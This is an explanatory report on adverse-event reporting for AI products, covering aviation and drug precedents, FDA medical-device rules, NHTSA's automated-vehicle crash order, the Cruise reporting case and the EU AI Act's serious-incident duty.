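# Adverse-event reporting by AI providers and regulators' access to use data

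## What an adverse-event report is and what it is for

Adverse-event reporting collects accounts of harm, and of malfunctions that could cause harm, from the people who make and use a product. Its purpose is to learn about dangers that nobody found before the product went on sale. Regulators of medicines, medical devices, aircraft and cars have relied on it for decades, and legislators and researchers have more recently taken it up for artificial intelligence (AI).

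Suppose a hospital uses software that reads chest scans and marks the ones that may show a tumour. It passes one patient's scan as clear. Eight months later the patient develops a cough, a new scan shows a tumour, and the radiologist sees that it was already there, though small, on the old scan. The radiologist complains to the company that sells the software. The company's staff log the complaint, retrieve the old scan, run it again, and discover that the software does badly on images from one make of scanner. The company reports the event to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Officials look for similar reports from other hospitals and press the company for details. The company then warns every hospital that owns that make of scanner and releases a corrected version of the software, and the hospitals recheck their old scans.

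The missed tumour is an *adverse event*, which is any harm, or malfunction that could cause harm, linked to the use of a product. Nobody has to prove the cause before reporting it. If the radiologist had read the first scan herself and caught the tumour that afternoon, the same error would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The company is the *provider*, the firm that develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and sells it under its own name. The hospital is the *deployer* because it uses the system in its own work.

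*Use data* are the records of a deployed system's use, which in this example are the scans and the software's results, and for a chatbot are the users' prompts and the replies. The *denominator* is the amount of use by which the number of harms is divided to get a failure rate. Twenty missed tumours is a failure rate of one in a hundred if 2,000 patients had a tumour and one in ten thousand if 200,000 did, but twenty reports alone don't show which rate is correct.

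In this story the regulator learned of the problem from a report. Its inspectors might instead have found the complaint on file during a visit to the company, or its lawyers might have sent an *information request*, a formal demand for specified records. The remaining channel is *direct access*, which lets the regulator's own staff see or query use data without waiting for the company to report. An analyst with such access might have noticed that the software marked unusually few scans from one make of machine, perhaps before any patient was harmed.

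### Thalidomide and Flight 514

In 1961 an Australian doctor wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe birth defects more often than usual among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug sold for nausea in pregnancy. The drug had left thousands of babies with deformed or missing limbs. Britain's government formed a drug safety committee, and its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, asked a physician named Bill Inman to devise an early-warning procedure (Killgore, 2015, *Seeing yellow*). The Yellow Card Scheme followed in 1964. It collects reports of *suspected* reactions, which a press release from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, describes as an early warning of possible hazards (*Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*). At first only doctors could file a card. Patients and carers have been able to do so since 2005, according to Testing Treatments,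 a guide to medical evidence.

The US Congress began requiring evidence of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Ten countries began monitoring drugs jointly through the World Health Organization in 1968. The programme had 178 members by November 2023, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre.

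Aviation's reporting system grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a Virginia mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for telling TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted a national system but saw that its enforcement role would discourage people from using one it ran. So the FAA paid for the system and NASA ran it, according to NASA's *Safety Depends on "Lessons Learned"* (2006). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

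Pilots who report to it get limited immunity, on terms that the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) spells out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule. It will impose no fine and suspend no certificate, however, if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and revealed no lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years;
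- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

A pilot's proof of having filed a report is a strip from the form, with the pilot's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back and keeps no copy. The FAA cannot use the report itself for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident, but it can act on what it learns from other sources.

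Immunity is not the only reason people file reports. The US pilots' association AOPA wrote in 2018 that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with infractions. NASA's newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports and says NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them. The newsletter concedes that no one can know how many crashes this prevented.

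### Seven design choices

Proposals for AI often take ASRS as the model, but it may not work as well in other industries. NASA also runs a close copy for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes this comparison in a review of reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper reduces the design of any such system to seven choices, listed below with the option used in ASRS.

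| Choice | Options | The aviation system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Everything short of an accident |
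| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, and a public database without names |

The hospital example illustrates the fourth row most clearly. The software's weakness with one make of scanner is a hazard. It becomes a situation once a hospital with that scanner installs the software. It becomes a near miss if the radiologist catches the software's error in time, and a harm event if she does not.

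Most of the other choices depend on whether the system is meant for learning or for accountability. An agency needs candid reports to learn from, but reporters who expect a fine will keep quiet, and holding companies to account requires names and the power to punish. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare for this reason, and suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems. They also doubt that AI developers would embrace a voluntary scheme as airlines did. The developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their industry has almost none of the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

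Near misses matter because they are much more common than incidents that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Mandatory schemes generally require reports only of deaths and serious injuries, so they leave out most of the incidents that could offer lessons.

Mandatory reporting appears to change companies' behaviour, though the wording of the requirement matters a good deal. The best evidence in the review is a 2023 study by Kesari of American data breach laws. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practices. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when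 the thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes running three kinds of reporting side by side. Under mandatory reporting, regulations oblige organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report what the mandate leaves out, often under published guidelines. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and differs only slightly from voluntary reporting. In the hospital case, the software company would report because it must, the radiologist would report because her profession encourages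 it, and the patient could use the citizen channel.

Dixon and Frase argue that voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting are each inadequate alone, for different reasons. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare omitted incidents and produced figures that could not be compared between states. Mandatory reporting misses whatever the drafters of the rules did not foresee. Citizen reporting, which was almost all that existed for AI when they wrote, depended on volunteers who catalogued news stories. The AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in September 2023, and the other main collection classified its entries differently. Dixon and Frase would have one authority set minimum requirements that each agency adapts to its own field. They also want an independent body to investigate the most serious incidents, and some AI equivalent of the flight recorder to preserve the technical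 facts.

### The case for AI reporting

In September 2024, the month he vetoed a broader AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most capable models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse-event reporting among other measures. They see four benefits. A regulator can discover harms it did not think to list in advance. Companies that see a pattern of trouble may fix it before it becomes a disaster. Reporting gives government and industry the same facts to work from. The cost is modest, because companies pay only when something happens and the agency mostly waits for reports.

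*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that testing is limited because developers cannot foresee how a general-purpose model will behave in real use, and their own models surprise them after release. It says that private companies hold most of the information about what happens after release. The brief compares this with social media, where no law made companies monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers reacted only after a crisis. It adds that a reporting system need not require a new agency or heavy spending.

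These endorsements are not independent, because the brief's three authors also contributed to the California report, and some of that report's authors had helped write the earlier federal advisory committee recommendation it builds on. The case therefore has to be judged on its reasoning, and the claim about cost is the weakest part. Bommasani and colleagues themselves mention an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to exceed the cost.

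The first benefit is in tension with the California report's advice on how to begin. The report favours starting with a short, tightly defined list of reportable harms, since a broad one would bury the serious cases under trivial ones, but a short list is likely to miss harms nobody expected. To address this, the report suggests reviewing and widening the list often, and letting users report voluntarily alongside the developers' mandatory reports. That seems reasonable, provided somebody reads the voluntary reports. The report also suggests that a developer could be exempted from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the advice, because if testing cannot find the most serious problems, it is odd to accept it in place of reports.

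California and New York have since placed reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train general models using more computing power than a threshold set in law. The EU's AI Act also contains a reporting duty.

### Somebody has to notice

Gailmard and colleagues call adverse-event reporting passive, which is more accurate than Bommasani and colleagues' description of it as a "proactive monitoring system". The agency waits for reports, and a report exists only if somebody noticed the event, connected it with the product and chose to tell someone.

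The problems in the thalidomide and Flight 514 cases were relatively easy to notice. The birth defects were severe and unusual enough for one doctor to remark on them, and a pilot who narrowly misses a mountain usually knows it. A person who gets a wrong answer from an AI system may be unable to tell that it is wrong, often because they asked about something they did not know. A job applicant whom a screening tool rejects unfairly sees only the rejection. Even in hospitals, where staff have reported errors for years, there is no standard way to recognise that AI played a part in an error, according to a speaker named Economou in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

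Even people who notice a harm seldom tell the government, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of harms. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a public authority. Professionals also worry about lawsuits. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Compliance has been low even with some mandatory schemes, including those for vaccine reactions.

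Use data exist whether or not anyone complains. The software company has a record of the scan that its product passed as clear, even if the radiologist never looks at it again. But that record contains only the verdict "clear". The diagnosis that proved it wrong was made eight months later and is in the hospital's files.

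## Reporting for medical devices and automated vehicles

American law addresses part of this problem by requiring the company to seek out information. A device manufacturer that learns its product may have injured someone must give the FDA whatever it can find out by contacting the hospital, searching its own records or testing the device. This duty comes from a 1995 rule, Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, which applies in the same words to hip implants and to software that reads scans. Companies that make or run automated vehicles have had a comparable duty to report crashes since 2021. Both industries have therefore sent the US government years of mandatory reports about AI products, and researchers have begun to assess how useful the medical device reports are.

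### From complaint to report

The reporting period starts on the day the manufacturer "becomes aware" of an event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), that is the day any employee acquires information reasonably suggesting that a reportable event occurred. In the hospital example, the period starts the day the radiologist's complaint reaches the company, even if a salesperson takes the call and the engineers need another month to trace the error to one make of scanner.

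Three kinds of event are reportable:

- a death that the device may have caused or contributed to;
- a serious injury that it may have caused or contributed to, which means one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage;
- a malfunction that, if it happened again, would probably play a part in someone's death or serious injury.

The wording on deaths and injuries covers any case in which the device may have been a factor, including through bad design, poor labelling or the user's own mistakes. The missed tumour would probably qualify, since eight months of growth can turn a treatable cancer into a life-threatening one.

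It is harder to decide whether the company must report a near miss, in which the radiologist catches the tumour herself. Nobody was hurt, so the company has to report only if the software malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to meet its performance specifications or otherwise failed to perform as intended. The specifications include the claims on the label. If one of those claims is that the software finds 95 tumours in 100, the company can argue that one miss is within specification and therefore not a malfunction.

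A company may also decide not to report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to it. The company must keep that person's reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read and copy it. Whether an event is reported therefore depends largely on how the company handles complaints internally.

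The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if the event calls for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health" or if the FDA has asked in writing for fast reports on that kind of event. Any information, including a trend analysis, may reveal the need for action, but the five days then start only once a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone whose job includes adverse-event reporting, becomes aware of that need.

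The form covers the patient, the event, the device and the person who complained. The manufacturer must investigate every event, explain any gap in the form, and report new information within 30 days of learning it. Filing is not an admission that the device was at fault. The 30-day deadline and the duty to investigate are unchanged in the June 2026 text of eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

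Hospitals must also report, but their duties are lighter. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, in each case within ten working days. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and physicians' offices don't have to report anything. If a private practice uses the scan-reading software, the company will therefore hear of a missed tumour only if somebody there decides to complain.

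The FDA can also let manufacturers submit periodic summaries, such as quarterly ones, instead of individual reports. Since 2018 it has allowed this for routine malfunctions in many kinds of device. Summaries save work on well-understood faults, such as a battery that drains early. They suit a new AI product less well, because someone has to know which faults are the same before grouping them.

### Trend reports in the European Union

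The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sets shorter deadlines and adds a kind of report that Part 803 lacks.

| Event | US manufacturer | EU manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a fault that might have led to it | 30 days | 10 days if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
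| A rise in less serious incidents | No separate report | Trend report |

An EU manufacturer that is unsure whether it has to report an incident must report it. Like the American rule, the EU regulation allows periodic summaries of similar incidents if the national authority agrees and either the manufacturer has found the cause or the incidents are common and well documented.

Trend reports cover incidents that don't need individual reports because they are minor or expected. The manufacturer states in its technical documentation how often it expects them. If their frequency or severity rises by a statistically significant amount, and the rise could upset the balance of the device's benefits and risks, the manufacturer must tell the authorities. *Materiovigilance in Perspective*, a review of how countries monitor device harms, lists trend reports as a type alongside initial, follow-up and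 final ones.

For AI, this is the most useful idea in either system, because it treats a change in a rate as worth reporting. But the manufacturer chooses the expected rate, the statistical method and the observation period, and an expected rate set too high can hide a real decline in performance. The count also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If radiologists catch only a tenth of the software's misses, the misses could double and add only a few complaints.

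### Reports on AI devices

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). For a long time, very few of them concerned standalone medical software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports on such software among the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, made the first systematic assessment of the database's AI reports. They linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two product types supplied 63 percent of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, with 319, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, with 275. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of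 the reports. That is hard to square with its own table, in which the four largest product types account for 82 percent.)

The reports were often missing basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
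| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps matter more for AI than for an implant because software that does well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or equipment. An analyst who doesn't know where the failures happened cannot look for that pattern. Manufacturers tried to fill some of the gaps. The glucose monitor's maker recorded that one user refused to help it troubleshoot and another never answered its messages.

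The categories were unreliable too. MAUDE sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Only two of the 943 reports were of deaths, and neither gave any sign that the device was involved. Some malfunction reports described a user's mistake, such as using an expired test strip. Babic and colleagues also object to an injury report about a false all-clear on a heart scan, which turned out to be a human analyst's error rather than the software's. That objection seems weaker, since Part 803 expressly covers injuries caused by user error, and a company that waited to establish the cause would miss its deadline. Because the rule is so broad, anyone who wants to count AI failures has to read the narratives in the reports.

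*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered AI devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for 5.2 percent of them and recalls for 5.8 percent. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to see. Recalls were slightly more common than reports, which suggests that some faults are found in other ways.

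Adverse events involving medical devices go unreported partly because clinicians often don't report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 percent had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so the size of this gap is less certain than its existence.

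### The sinus surgery reports

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI-assisted surgical and diagnostic devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Acclarent, which sold the device at the time, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to it. The FDA has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the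 instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

The rise is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries. Reuters gives no figure for how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it ten times as often afterward, reports would have risen roughly tenfold without any change in safety. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, responded that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. Its description of the reports is fair, but the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because a database that doesn't record causes could not supply such evidence even if the AI were to blame.

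Reuters also searched the database more widely and found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8 percent, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share of AI failures could be higher or lower, because a surgeon or patient often cannot tell whether the software was at fault. In 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an event in one case. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed, and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. Outsiders cannot check Medtronic's conclusion without its recordings.

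### Reports that arrive late

Accurate reports can also arrive too late to help. A study in *The BMJ* examined 4,432,548 reports on medical devices of all kinds from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the date manufacturers said they learned of an event with the date the FDA received their report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, manufacturers filed 71 percent of the reports within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

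The press release opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, which is too high. Of the reports with valid dates, 600,497 missed the deadline, and the larger figure appears to add the 685,094 reports whose dates were missing or invalid. The smaller number is still serious because it includes 1,004 reports of deaths, about 7 percent of all death reports in the study. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those on low-risk devices.

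Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so this looks more like a failure at a few firms than a deadline that nobody can meet. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million service records dating back to 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020. BD said these were not customer complaints that it had held back. But Part 803 makes no exception for service records. If an employee had information in 2018 that reasonably suggested a reportable event, the 30 days began then, wherever the information was filed. The episode also shows that an inspection can lead a company to file reports that it had not filed under the duty to report alone.

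The study could not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone. It recommends warning letters, follow-up enforcement, and a required field for the date the manufacturer learned of the event. These measures would be cheap, and the required field would at least stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by leaving the date blank.

### Faults without a broken part

Even punctual and complete reports would miss much of what goes wrong with AI. Part 803 was developed around hardware, where an investigator can often examine the pump that stopped or the wire that snapped. Each report covers one event, usually involving one patient and one device, but many AI faults exist only as a pattern across patients.

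Babic and colleagues point out that if a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call this a malfunction, because the program also gave a 20 percent chance that the patient was healthy. If the program gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is miscalibrated, since about 80 of them should have been. But the miscalibration doesn't show in any single patient's record, so each patient's doctor has nothing to report.

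Gradual decline is invisible for the same reason. Suppose the scan-reading software finds 95 percent of tumours when it goes on sale, and 2,000 of the patients it screens each year have one. It misses 100 a year, as expected from its label. After some hospitals replace their scanners, it finds only 90 percent and misses 200 a year. Each miss looks just like the earlier ones, so someone can discover the change only by comparing the software's results with later diagnoses for hundreds of patients.

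Engineers call this kind of decline *drift*, and Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In *covariate shift*, the patients or their images change while the relation between an image and the disease stays the same, as when software trained on data from younger men is used on older ones. In *concept drift*, the relation itself changes, so a pattern that used to indicate disease no longer indicates it to the same degree. If x is the software's input and y is the patient's true condition, covariate shift is a change in the distribution P(x) and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Neither is an adverse event under the American rule, and the form has no place to record either.

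A third fault is unfair treatment of similar patients. A reliable program should give similar answers for patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. Mathematically, this is the Lipschitz property, which requires that the distance between two outputs never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer program that has learned to react to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It would raise more false alarms for paler patients, even if the moles were equally harmless. Detecting this fault requires comparing at least two patients, but each report describes only one.

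People also adapt to poor software in ways that produce no reports. If a triage program gives useless advice, doctors may stop reading it. The program then hurts no one, and few people would think to report it as a malfunction.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update disclosing significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, with tests for instability and for differences between patient groups. They also discuss labels that describe the people whose data the developer used to train and test the software. A hospital could learn from such a label that its own patients are different, but not that the software's performance had since declined.

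The FDA has moved some way in this direction. Its 2025 draft guidance, described in *From Bench to Bedside*, recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Rotalinti (2026) likewise argues for treating drift as an expected and manageable part of using AI in clinics. The data are hard to get because the hospitals hold the later diagnoses. Without those diagnoses, a quarterly update would show a change in the scans but could not measure the resulting errors.

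### The crash order for automated vehicles

A car crash is much easier to notice than a missed tumour, and the vehicle has usually recorded it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. Its Standing General Order binds the companies NHTSA names on an attached list. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, is dated April 24, 2025 and took effect that June.

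The order covers two classes of technology. *Level 2 driver assistance* can steer while braking or accelerating, but the human must pay attention throughout. An *automated driving system* does all of the driving, at least in some circumstances. This class includes robotaxis and systems that may ask a human to take over. A crash counts if the technology was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver just before it.

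| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Lesser damage | Monthly, if the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck something | No report |

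The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. A customer's claim, a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. If the company later learns something materially new about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA publishes the reports, and companies may ask it to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

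The 2025 amendment loosened the order but kept it in force. Before then, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth. A tow-away was enough to require a report for driver assistance, and there was no $1,000 threshold for automated systems. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government said the changes would sharpen the focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary work. Some observers had expected the order to be repealed, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

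Allowing four extra days to report probably does little harm, since a fuller report on day five may be more useful than an incomplete one on day one. Dropping tow-away crashes from the reporting requirement is a bigger loss. A crash that wrecks a car but happens to leave its occupants unhurt is much like a near miss, and may reveal the same fault as a fatal one.

The order runs for three years from its date of issue and will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews or replaces it. The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

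### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports by company, but they don't show which company has the lowest crash rate, because the order requires companies to report crashes and not miles driven. Suppose that in one year, one robotaxi company has 50 crashes over 25 million miles and another has 10 over one million miles. The first would report five times as many crashes, even though it had two per million miles and the second had ten.

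Adding mileage would help, but several other differences would remain:

- A taxi in a crowded city centre meets more hazards per mile than a car on a motorway.
- Robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes, while makers of driver assistance need not.
- A company whose cars transmit data after a collision will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.
- A crash counts whoever caused it, so a robotaxi that another driver hits from behind can appear in the data.
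- Where two companies share responsibility for a vehicle, for instance its manufacturer and its operator, only one of them normally has to report.

Comparing one company's reports over time is more reliable, but the reporting thresholds changed in June 2025. If a carmaker's driver-assistance reports fell after that month, it may only have stopped reporting tow-away crashes.

Counts are still useful for deciding what to investigate. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles, and that they killed three people and injured 11 others. The count is little evidence of whether openpilot is more dangerous than its rivals, but five crashes of the same kind are a good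 reason to examine how it handles stopped vehicles.

NHTSA may eventually get better measures through a planned rule on assessing automated driving systems. According to the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA would identify metrics for the rule to predict and track safety outcomes. Some governments already receive live data from vehicles, which could supply the missing mileage.

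### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to prosecutors (Local News Matters, 2024).

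Cruise filed a crash report with NHTSA, as the order required, but the report did not mention the dragging. The omission made the event look like a crash that a human driver had set in motion and that the robotaxi had little chance to avoid. The dragging exposed a dangerous fault in Cruise's own software, which had failed to recognise a person under the car and had then moved the car. The same fault could have caused another dragging by any car in the fleet.

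Regulators learned the rest from video and from one another. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, later wrote that the footage it saw at an October 3 meeting with Cruise staff ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the remaining footage, received it on October 13, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had played the video, or tried to, over poor internet connections, and had not told officials what it showed. The firm's report, released in January 2024, also disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke 2024).

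NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had provided a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which spares a company a trial if it keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024) and requires Cruise to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

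The fines were small for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA's fine was about 1 percent of the current maximum for a related series of violations. Losing its California permits, which took Cruise's driverless cars off the streets of San Francisco, was probably the heavier punishment.

The current order would not prevent a similar omission. It requires a company to update its report when it has new information in any of nine fields, including vehicle damage, airbags and the vehicle's movement before the crash. The only place to describe what a car does after the impact would be the narrative, which the company writes itself and may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Another of the nine fields covers the availability of data, which at least helps investigators identify which recordings to demand.

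## Reporting duties in AI laws

The device and vehicle rules apply to AI only where it is part of a product that a regulator already oversees. No one has to report to the FDA or NHTSA when hiring software rejects qualified women or when a thief copies a company's most capable model. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that fill part of this gap. The EU has one reporting duty for AI in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general models, while the state laws cover only frontier developers.

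### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest requirements on *high-risk* systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk.

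The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report every *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
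- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Within these limits, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm, or, after a death, as soon as it suspects this. It may file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

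An incident must lead to harm, so the duty does not cover near misses. If a recruiter notices that the software has marked down every applicant with a foreign name, and corrects the scores before rejecting anyone, the provider probably has nothing to report. The EU's medical device regulation also covers faults that might have led to serious harm.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance explaining the duty by August 2, 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft the following month, with comments open until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The guidance still appears to be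 a draft, so companies cannot yet rely on its interpretations.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* tests causation by whether the harm would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the incident. It counts indirect harm, including cases in which a person made the final decision. For example, a physician might misdiagnose a patient after relying on a wrong image analysis, or a company might consider only the applicants its software has approved. Most high-risk systems advise people instead of acting alone, so a provider could otherwise blame the person in nearly every case.

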